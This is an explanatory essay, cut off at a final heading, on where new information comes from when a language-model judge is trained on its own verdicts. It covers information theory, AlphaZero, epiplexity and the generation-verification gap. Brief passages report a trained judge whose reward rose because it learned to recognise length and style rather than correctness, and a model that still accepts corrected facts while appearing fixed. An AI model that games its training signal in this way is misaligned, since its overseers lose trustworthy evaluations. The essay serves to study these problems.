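# Where the new information comes from when a model improves its own judging

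## What a self-improving judge is, and why its gains look impossible

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. People mostly use these models to produce answers, but a model can also evaluate them. Given a question and one or more candidate answers, it returns a verdict, such as "correct", a grade, or a choice of the better of two. A model in this role is called a judge, though papers also call it a verifier, evaluator, checker or critic. The model that produces the answers is called the generator, and it is often the same model with a different instruction.

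Judges have become common because human marking is slow and expensive. Developers use them to compare models and to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. A judge's errors carry over into those comparisons and rewards, so developers want better judges, preferably without paying people to label more answers. Some research groups have tried training the judge on its own judgments, and in several of these experiments the judge got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is puzzling because nobody seems to have told the model anything new, and by the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing the data one already has cannot add information about the world.

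### How to score a judge

Telling whether a judge has improved requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict on each item from a source other than the judge, such as an answer key or human experts. For yes-or-no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The share of wrong answers that it accepts is its false-positive rate. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 80% of the answers on a test are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the ground truth 80% of the time.

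The share of answers that a judge passes is an even worse guide. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If half of a generator's answers are right, this judge passes 45% + 15% = 60% of them. Its pass rate overstates the accuracy of any generator below 75% and understates the accuracy of any generator above that. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, had a related problem when training a judge for mathematics, code and logic. All their correct training solutions came from a family of models that writes at length, and all the wrong ones came from a terse family. The judge's training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, because it had learned to recognise length and style.

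Many tests use pairs of answers instead. *JudgeBench* (2024), by Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels based on objective correctness. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, so a habit of preferring the first answer doesn't raise its score. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, often did little better than guessing. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives accuracies between 69% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 87% (Qwen3 32B) for six models on RewardBench 2, another test of judges. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The judge in the worked example below is right 80% of the time, which is ordinary by comparison with these results.

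### Loops, open and closed

Self-training runs in rounds. In each round, the current model produces answers, verdicts or both, a script turns them into training examples or rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The next round starts from the adjusted model. A pseudo-label is a label that the model made itself and trains on as if it were true. The judge may be frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the model it scores changes, or co-moving, meaning each round updates the judge too.

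An outside signal is anything in training that depends on the truth and does not come from the model's current state, such as a human label, the result of running a program, or a fixed rubric (a written list of criteria). A training loop is closed if it has no outside signal and every example and reward comes from the model itself.

### The data processing inequality

Let X stand for the truth about some question and Z for whatever one has to go on. Mutual information, written I(X; Z), is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. With H for uncertainty and the bar for "given",

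I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

If Z has nothing to do with X, this is zero, and it is never negative.

Now suppose someone computes a new variable Z′ from Z, perhaps with some random noise, and without looking at X again. By the data processing inequality, I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z). The proof is short. The chain rule of information theory lets one split the information in a pair into what one member carries and what the other adds to it, and one may start with either:

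I(X; Z, Z′) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Z′ | Z) = I(X; Z′) + I(X; Z | Z′).

The term I(X; Z′ | Z) is zero because Z′ provides no information about X beyond what Z provides. Therefore, I(X; Z′) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | Z′). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z′) cannot exceed I(X; Z).

Li and colleagues apply this to training. In a closed loop the current model generates data and the next model learns from that data, so everything in the next model comes from the current one and from random noise:

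I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model).

Their version has the next model learn from the generated data alone, whereas most real loops keep the old weights and adjust them. The bound survives, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, show: the old weights, together with data that came out of them, still hold no more about X than the old weights did. If an outside signal S enters, the next model depends on the current model and S together, and the chain rule gives

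I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model).

The added term is the information S gives about the truth beyond what the model already has. Training can use at most this much, and may use very little of it.

Li and colleagues count frozen judges among the outside signals. Such a judge can add new information if it learned from human labels elsewhere, but a frozen copy of the starting model can only restore what later rounds have lost. Everything in that loop still comes from the first model, so no later model can hold more information about X than the first one did.

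Blalock, in the newsletter dblalock, had raised the same tension for generated training data in general and proposed filtering as the answer. A model that occasionally produces a good sample will produce many if sampled for long enough, and a filter that recognises the good ones can collect them into a useful training set. If the filter is a set of tests for computer programs, the new information clearly comes from the tests. But filtering doesn't explain where the information comes from when the filter is the model's own judgment and that judgment is what improves.

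### What closed loops do in practice

A related argument concerns the diversity of a model's outputs rather than its information. Suppose each new model imitates a mixture of fresh real data, with share α, and samples from the previous model. If the imitation were perfect and α stayed constant above zero, the gap to the real distribution would be multiplied by 1 − α every round. If α is zero, each model learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs. An output with a probability of one in a million is missing from a million samples about 37% of the time, and when it is missing, a model that fits its sample exactly will never produce it again. Diversity falls, and small errors in the average accumulate because there is no real data to correct them. The argument assumes that α goes to zero, that the models have enough capacity to fit their samples closely, and that they imitate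 everything they receive. The last assumption fails in a loop with a judge, because the judge favours some outputs over others.

Researchers call this decay "model collapse", a term that *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces to Shumailov and colleagues. Some researchers find that errors level off if the real data stay in the training set alongside the generated text, while others argue that this only delays the collapse.

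Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested self-training without a judge of correctness on the open OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens (word pieces) and then trained on them. When it wrote without a prompt, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger. Selecting the text by how predictable it was to the model did not help. By contrast, training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6. The declines were gradual, but no variant of self-training improved on its starting average. Nakamura and colleagues infer that the successes in other papers come from pipelines designed by people, which bring in intelligence from outside. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiments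 don't test it because they include no such pipeline.

Li and colleagues trained a judge in a closed loop, with its own earlier outputs as the training signal. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and mark replies accordingly. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly everything. A judge that rejects everything provides no information about quality, so the case fits the theorem. But Li and colleagues give no figures for this result, and a judge that drifted towards accepting everything would have fitted the theorem just as well.

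The theorem doesn't explain every decline. Wang and colleagues ran a self-training loop for 15 rounds on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and was down to 28.9% by round 15, while the average number of different correct solutions per problem, out of eight attempts, fell from 2.6 to 1.4. This happened even though the script checked the model's answers against the ground truth throughout the run, so an outside signal, though it makes a gain possible, doesn't guarantee one.

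### A coin, a judge and a checker

A small example gives a feel for the quantities. A judge sees two answers, one right and one wrong, in an order that a fair coin decides. The truth X is the position of the right answer, which is one bit. The judge is right 80% of the time, whichever way the coin fell. After the verdict, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits,

so the verdict carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

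Next, a developer retrains the judge on only its own verdicts. The training is slightly imperfect, and the new judge flips 5% of the verdicts at random. It is right when it copies a right verdict or flips a wrong one, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and each verdict now carries 0.22 bits. A better training method could lose less information, but no method that works from the verdicts alone could raise the amount above 0.28 bits per verdict.

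Suppose instead that the judge is paired with an outside checker that is also right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the judge's. The two agree on 68% of the pairs, and where they agree they are right 94% of the time. Where they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Together their verdicts carry 0.46 bits, 0.18 more than the judge's alone. They are still right only 80% of the time if they have to choose an answer for every pair, but their agreement shows which verdicts are more reliable, so a training script can keep only the pairs on which they agree.

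Real checkers are rarely this independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of frontier judges (the most capable models) from different companies have an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, an earlier test of judges. At that correlation, the two judges in the example would together provide 0.36 bits, with the second adding 0.08 instead of 0.18. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07. A weaker judge from a different source may therefore add more new information than a second strong one.

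### What the theorem leaves open

The inequality limits how much information a judge has, which is different from how accurate it is. A judge that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits per verdict, the same as one that is right 80% of the time, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse the verdicts. Knowing about the fault takes only one more bit for the whole set of items. On a thousand pairs, reversing the verdicts raises the number that are right from about 200 to about 800. An outside signal far too small to contain the answers can therefore produce a large gain in accuracy.

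The retrained judge in the coin example had only the old verdicts to learn from, but in a real loop the bound applies to the model's weights, which may hold much more information about the truth than any one verdict expresses. Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of criteria, and all 16 scorings agreed on every criterion for only 24% of the responses. Where such disagreement is random, pooling the runs gives a better verdict than a single run does. Training the model towards the pooled verdict, a form of what researchers call sharpening, would then raise its accuracy without any new information. Each verdict would contain more information about the truth, while the information in the weights would stay level or fall, as the theorem requires.

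Some truths follow from what one already knows. The rules of multiplication determine that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, so the answer has no uncertainty in the information-theoretic sense. H(X) is zero, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. But someone with pencil and paper still has to work to find the factors. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to the same mismatch in mathematics, where people derive new knowledge from axioms, and in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone. They propose measuring information for a bounded observer, which has limited computing time and does not see every consequence of what it knows. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of reusable structure that such an observer can learn from data.

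That gives three possible explanations for why a judge improves when trained on its own verdicts. The model may already have had the information, and training only made its verdicts reflect it. Computation may have made the information usable, as a long calculation gets an answer from known rules. Or an outside signal may have entered the training unnoticed. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same experiment.

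Outside signals are easy to overlook because they take many forms. Human labels and rubrics are the most obvious. A prompt can also carry a signal if its author knew what a good answer looks like and wrote that in. Answers from other models carry some of what those models learned. An interpreter, the program that runs code, returns results that don't come from any model. A validation set, the labelled examples that researchers keep aside to check progress, adds information as soon as they use it to decide when to stop. Choosing the best of 15 rounds adds up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, and a single bit was enough to correct the reversed judge. The pretraining text, from which the model first learned, is a borderline case. Whatever the model learned from it before the loop began counts as the model's own. But if the loop goes back to that text, for instance by using the opening words of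 real documents as prompts, as Nakamura and colleagues did in some of their runs, it is no longer closed.

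## AlphaZero: a judge of positions trained from the rules alone

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), started with no pretraining text, human games or labelled positions. Its judge is a value network that estimates how a game will end from a board position. The network's first estimates were random, but they became good enough to support superhuman play. Everything it learned about chess came from the rules, the training procedure and a great deal of computing. This makes AlphaZero the clearest case for the second explanation, that computation makes information usable.

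### Search, play, score, train

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that serves as both judge and generator. It outputs a verdict v, which is the expected result for the player to move (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), and p, a probability for each possible move.

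Before each move the program searches. In training it simulates 800 continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely and good and that the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates the positions these simulations reach. Moves that hold up well attract more simulations, and the share of simulations that each move received becomes π, a better set of move probabilities than p. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

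l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss pulls the network's evaluation of each position towards the result of the game that position came from. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The judge is trained to predict the result of a finished game, not its own earlier evaluations. Those evaluations still matter because they guide the search. The value v learns to predict who wins when AlphaZero plays itself, which early in training is a poor guide to who would win with perfect play. For example, a winning position is labelled −1 if the player to move later blunders and loses. The labels become more accurate as the play improves.

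The search also judges positions better than the network alone. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides, so the largest evaluation error in a line of play carries through to the final choice of move. AlphaZero averages the network's evaluations over many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the errors tend to cancel.

AlphaZero's judge changes along with the player during training. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, guarded against bad updates by letting a new network generate training games only after it had won 55% of its games against the previous best network. AlphaZero dropped that check and updated a single network continually.

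AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish with three hours per game, it won 155 games and lost 6, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*.

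These results measure the whole program, not the accuracy of its judge. But AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. To win with nearly 900 times fewer positions, AlphaZero must have evaluated them better, chosen them better, or both.

### A game small enough to solve

We can check the judge's verdicts against the truth in a simpler game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

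We can solve this game by working backwards from the end. A player facing an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses against a competent opponent. With five, six or seven, the right move is to leave four. With eight, the player to move loses again, because every move leaves five, six or seven. The pattern continues, so every multiple of four is a losing position for the player to move.

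Now suppose that a judge has to learn this from play. It keeps one estimate for each pile size, and in the first round both players move at random. After enough games, its estimates match the win rates under random play:

| Stones left | Truth for the player to move | Win rate under random play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | 100% |
| 2 | won | 50% |
| 3 | won | 50% |
| 4 | lost | 33% |
| 5 | won | 56% |
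| 6 | won | 54% |
| 7 | won | 52% |
| 8 | lost | 46% |

Even random games contain some information about a position's true value, but they contain less the further the position is from the end of the game. The position with four stones stands out clearly, the one with eight stands out only slightly, and at twelve the win rate is 49.6%.

In the second round, each player leaves the opponent the pile with the lowest estimate. This is already perfect play from every pile of up to 13 stones, so the results of those games are now correct and the judge's estimates move to 0% or 100%. From 14 stones, the players should leave 12, but they leave 13 because the first round put it at 49.5%, slightly below the estimate for 12. By the third round, the judge's estimates for 12 and 13 are correct, so the players also get 14 right. The rules determine the result at the end of the game, and correct estimates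 spread from there to larger piles.

The judge has become more accurate, although the rules implied every verdict from the start. Someone who knows only that a quarter of all pile sizes are lost has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a random pile is lost, while someone who can work backwards has none. Training moved the judge from the first state towards the second, and its only outside input was the rule for scoring an empty pile. Because of that input the loop isn't strictly closed, but the rule amounts to one bit, and an unlimited number of verdicts follow from it.

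Training may not learn to judge positions correctly even when the rules determine every verdict and a short test would give it. Nim is a relative of the stone game, and its rules determine the verdicts just as firmly. There are several piles, and a player may take any number of stones from one of them. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one below the other, a position is lost exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that programs in the style of AlphaZero have serious difficulty learning Nim, and more as the board grows. The test depends on parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Seeing all but one of the digits in a column gives no clue about its parity, so a partly learned test doesn't improve the program's judgments. Noisy labels from self-play make the test even harder to learn.

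### Information for an observer with limited time

Shannon's measure of information, on which the data processing inequality rests, gives zero bits for the correct verdicts here, as it did for the prime factors of 8,051. Kolmogorov complexity, the other standard measure, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, however long that program takes to run. The rules of chess, the AlphaZero algorithm and a seed for its random numbers make up a short program that outputs the trained network. By this measure also, the network contains hardly more information than the rules and the algorithm, even though it takes up megabytes and took thousands of processor hours to train.

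Finzi and colleagues trace both failures to the same assumption, an observer with unlimited computing time. For such an observer, having the algorithm is as good as having the result. Their alternative starts from a time limit T and considers only programs that can assign probabilities to the possible data within that limit. Each program P gives a description of the data X in two parts: the program itself, which is |P| bits long, and the bits still needed to pick out the actual data, on average E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. Let P* be the program for which the total is shortest. Then

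S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the structure the observer can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to that observer. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either. A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats every string as equally likely describes it as well as any program can.

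Under these definitions, a calculation can add information. A first example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The output's Shannon entropy is still k, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to n, assuming that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally do. Its epiplexity stays near zero, so the generator adds only randomness, which doesn't help a judge.

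To estimate the two quantities on real data, they train neural networks of various sizes for various lengths of time and look for the shortest total description within a computing budget. Counting the raw weights would overstate the structure, since a large network may have learned very little. One method instead uses the loss curve, which tracks how badly the network predicts each new piece of data. The area between the curve and its final level is a rough estimate of epiplexity. This area is small if the loss never falls, or falls at once and then stays flat, and large if the loss falls slowly over a long time.

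The second method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, and adds up the gap between their predictions at every step (the KL divergence, in bits). It is typically two to ten times slower than the loss-curve method, but it yields an actual code for the student with a known running time. The loss-curve method relies on a heuristic and usually gives figures several times higher, though both methods mostly rank data in the same order by how much structure they have.

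The clearest experiment uses cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules, known by number:

- Rule 15 produces regular patterns. The models learned it quickly, and both measures were low.
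- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The loss didn't improve, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no measurable epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture of disorder and patterns that travel and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the models trained, and epiplexity was high.

The three programs are almost identical and do the same amount of computation, yet only one created much that a model could learn. So computation can create learnable structure, but the amount of computation doesn't determine how much structure it creates.

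The observer's computing power also matters. In another experiment with rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate rows. With enough computing power, these models suddenly became the better choice and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. Models that had to predict the last row directly needed a longer program, a collection of facts about which patterns occur and how they collide.

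Chess seems similar. A short program could judge every position perfectly by working backwards from every possible ending, but it would take far too long to run. The value network is a much longer program that produces an approximate estimate in a fraction of a second. In the stone game, the fast program happens to be short as well, which is why a person can find it.

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the final board after them, the other with the board first. The second format is harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on chess puzzles, the two kinds of model did about equally well, but the board-first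 models were clearly better at assessing which side stood better, which is a judge's task. This is consistent with the hope that structure helps, but the gain depended on the task. The definition of epiplexity also doesn't require the structure to be about the truth, so a judge that trains on its own verdicts could extract a good deal of structure from its own mistakes.

### An older puzzle about deduction

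Philosophers have also run into this difficulty. In a common formal account of knowledge, a person knows whatever holds in every possible world compatible with their information. Logical truths hold in all possible worlds, so on this account everyone knows all of them. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* notes that this includes logical truths of any length, whatever a person's memory or time to reason. A chess player who knew the rules would therefore already know the value of every position and have no use for a value network. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, calls the assumption that everyone knows all logical truths "obviously mistaken" and concedes that it looks like a grave objection to the whole account.

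The same problem arises for information. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, start from the usual measure, on which a statement P carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits. A logical truth has probability 1, so it carries none. A conclusion follows from premises exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth, so by this measure no valid argument can add information to its premises. They quote Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1973 called this the "scandal of deduction" and asked "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" He thought logic and mathematics would be pointless if there were no such sense.

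One reply, from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that a theorem is new only in the psychological sense that it makes people aware of something they were already committed to. Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let us see directly that a conclusion follows. Truth tables do this for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but a table doubles in length with each added basic statement, so nobody can write one out for more than a few dozen.

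Hintikka answered by distinguishing depth information, which deduction cannot increase, from surface information, which it can. The distinction doesn't show how deduction could be informative in the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which Hintikka regarded as trivial because a mechanical procedure settles every question in it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that a procedure is little help if it takes too long to run. They instead grade deductions by how many layers of temporary assumptions each one needs ("suppose A; then suppose B as well"), and treat only those that need none as uninformative.

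Their version suits AlphaZero better than Hintikka's does. Chess also has a mechanical procedure that would settle every position, so by Hintikka's standard a value network would have nothing to discover. Their version also fits AlphaZero's search through possible moves, which consists of nested suppositions about moves that nobody has made.

The statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about computer chess in the 1970s, proposed "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through calculation alone, with no new observation. For example, a person can reasonably give a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is a 7, then revise that to 0 or 1 after calculating the digit. A value network's estimates behave in the same way. The position already has a correct evaluation, and the estimate moves towards it as the computation proceeds.

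### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built into AlphaZero. It includes the layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum length after which a game counts as a draw. Most of it, though, comes from the rules, which specify what positions can follow from a move, when a game is over and who has won.

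A language model that judges essays, advice or research plans has no such rules to define when an argument is over or to score it exactly. Without an exact score, the mechanism that worked for the stones can go wrong with no visible sign. Suppose the judge had to decide who wins when the pile is empty, and got this backwards. Training would run just as smoothly, and verdicts would spread outwards from the end as before, but now piles of 1, 5, 9 and so on would come out as lost. The verdicts would all be consistent with one another, and the players would become unbeatable at the opposite game, in which taking the last stone loses. The judge would misjudge half of all pile sizes in the original game, whereas a judge that called every pile won would misjudge only a quarter. Further self-play could not correct the error, because the one bit needed, who wins when the pile is empty, has to come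 from outside.

Some of what language models judge is closer to a game. Rules that the model may well have learned in pretraining determine whether a calculation is correct or whether a step in a proof follows from the previous one. More computation can improve these judgments without new information from outside, and for computer code, an interpreter can supply something close to a final score. Other judgments depend on facts that can't be calculated. A judge of medical advice can work out whether a dose matches the patient's weight, but it must have read or been told whether the drug works.

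## Recognising an answer before being able to produce it

AlphaZero's network kept improving because it was trained to match its search, which chose better moves than the network alone. A language model may have a similar advantage if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. For example, the prime factors of 8,051 are much easier to check than to find. Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap. A model that has it can write many answers, judge them, and train on the ones it accepts. This explains how a model's answers can improve without outside help, but it is less clear whether the gap can also explain how its judging improves.

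### Measuring the gap

The usual definition comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. Let f be the generator and g the judge, which may be the same model. J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, or simply the share that are right if each question has a definite answer. The judge scores every answer, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The reweighted generator f[w(g)] gives each answer y to a question x a probability of

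f[w(g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(g's score for y),

and the gap is the improvement that this brings:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. The judge accepts 32 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 32 are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. Here it is 24/60, or 0.4.

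The gap doesn't measure how accurate the judge is. The judge in this example judges 74 of the 100 answers correctly. A stricter judge that accepts only 4 right answers and 1 wrong one judges 63 correctly, but 80% of the answers it accepts are right, so its gap is 40 points. With this kind of filter, the gap is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

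### What the models of 2023 and 2024 could do

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models (models with no training after pretraining) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. One of the exceptions, reported in a table in the paper, is the smallest Qwen-2 model, which had a gap of 3.4 points when it scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct".

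In larger models, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, provided that the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and judge. The gap grew when they used a larger judge with the same generator. It shrank when they kept the judge and used a larger generator, because the larger generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

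The subject mattered as much as the model's size. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, but filtering changed the accuracy of all four Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to about 26%. The three smaller models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a finished Sudoku, even though this takes only a few simple comparisons.

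Repeating the process soon stopped helping. Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models on answers that the models themselves had accepted, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models became more likely to produce a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce one in many attempts, because their answers had become less varied. Part of the first round's gain came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judging.

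The gap doesn't seem to grow with scale in newer models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found almost no gain when the stronger reasoning models judged their own answers. These models already check their work as they write, so a separate round of judging has fewer errors left to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

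### Facts, calculations and taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising an answer and producing it. A factual gap is between recognising a name and recalling it. A computational gap is between checking a solution and finding one, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is between recognising good prose and writing it, and it is the hardest to study because there is no agreed ground truth.

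For the last two, judging an answer is easier than producing one mainly because producing it takes a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any judge can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the two differ only in how much computation the search takes. It argues informally that the gap should be wider in creative work, where an answer has to be new as well as good. Facts can't be calculated, so a factual gap has to come from information already in the weights that the model can't yet put into an answer.

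To study how the gap between recognising an answer and producing it opens and closes, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on ten paraphrases of every fact. The training text contained only statements. In the tests, the models had to either supply the answer to a question or say whether a proposed answer was right.

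In all eight models, judging improved before answering did. For a while, a model could reliably tell the true cure from a false one but almost never name it. The gap usually closed with more training, though in the smaller Phi model it never did. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly throughout.

A model might recognise an answer before it can produce it because recognition takes less information. Suppose a question has 1,000 plausible answers and training has narrowed them to 20, including the right one. A model that picks one of the 20 at random is right 5% of the time. But if it judges proposed answers by accepting those 20 and rejecting the rest, it always accepts the right answer and rejects 980 of the 999 wrong ones, or 98%. Narrowing the answers to 20 gives the model 5.6 of the 10 bits needed to name the right one, which is enough to judge answers this accurately.

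However, this model would gain nothing from judging its own answers, because everything it writes comes from the 20 candidates it accepts. That may explain why Song and colleagues, who had models judge their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia, while Davidson and colleagues, who supplied the candidates from outside, found a large one.

When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them also declined, but slowly, and then levelled off. After training on sentences that changed the answer to a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The training sentences had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong. Someone who tested only the models' answers would have concluded that the correction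 had worked.

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time. They asked about share prices, which are written about a great deal, basketball scores, which get a fair amount of coverage, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little, from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the least documented facts. They could recognise but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both when there was more still. Share prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers didn't fully reach it for any year.

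For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it rejected its own wrong answers just as often, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and the example of the 20 candidates suggests that the real gain would be smaller. More reasoning before answering did not meaningfully change accuracy, as expected for facts that can't be worked out.

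### A judging ability that needs little training

If the information is already in the weights, a little training might be enough to bring it out. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, using open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, answer a request and then predict the marks from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

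Zhang and colleagues measured agreement as (1 − e/9)², where e is the average error in marks. With only a few examples in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.63 on one test set, which corresponds to an error of roughly 1.8 marks. They compare this with random guessing, but a model that always predicted a typical mark would also beat that, because marks cluster in the middle of the scale. The untrained model did in fact do worst where GPT-5.4's marks were very high or very low.

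Training alternated between two steps. The first rewarded the model for good answers and for accurately predicting the marks GPT-5.4 would give them. In the second, a script replaced the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's marks, left the answers unchanged, and trained the model only on the marks. After 15 cycles on 160 requests, agreement between the model's predictions and GPT-5.4's marks rose to 0.73, with an error of about 1.3 marks. A comparison method that used only the first step reached 0.68 with about 5,000 requests. Agreement also rose with two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the model had learned more than GPT-5.4's peculiarities.

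The loop was not closed, because every target came from GPT-5.4, an outside and much stronger model, and a mark on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits. The figure of 160 also understates the signal, because the model wrote new answers to the same requests in each cycle and received new marks for them. The rapid improvement supports the idea that much of the ability was already there, but the experiment can't separate what training brought out from what GPT-5.4 added. The marks were also not ground truth, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the predictions with human ratings. The model became better at anticipating other judges, but it is unclear whether it became better at judging quality.

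### Catching up with the judge

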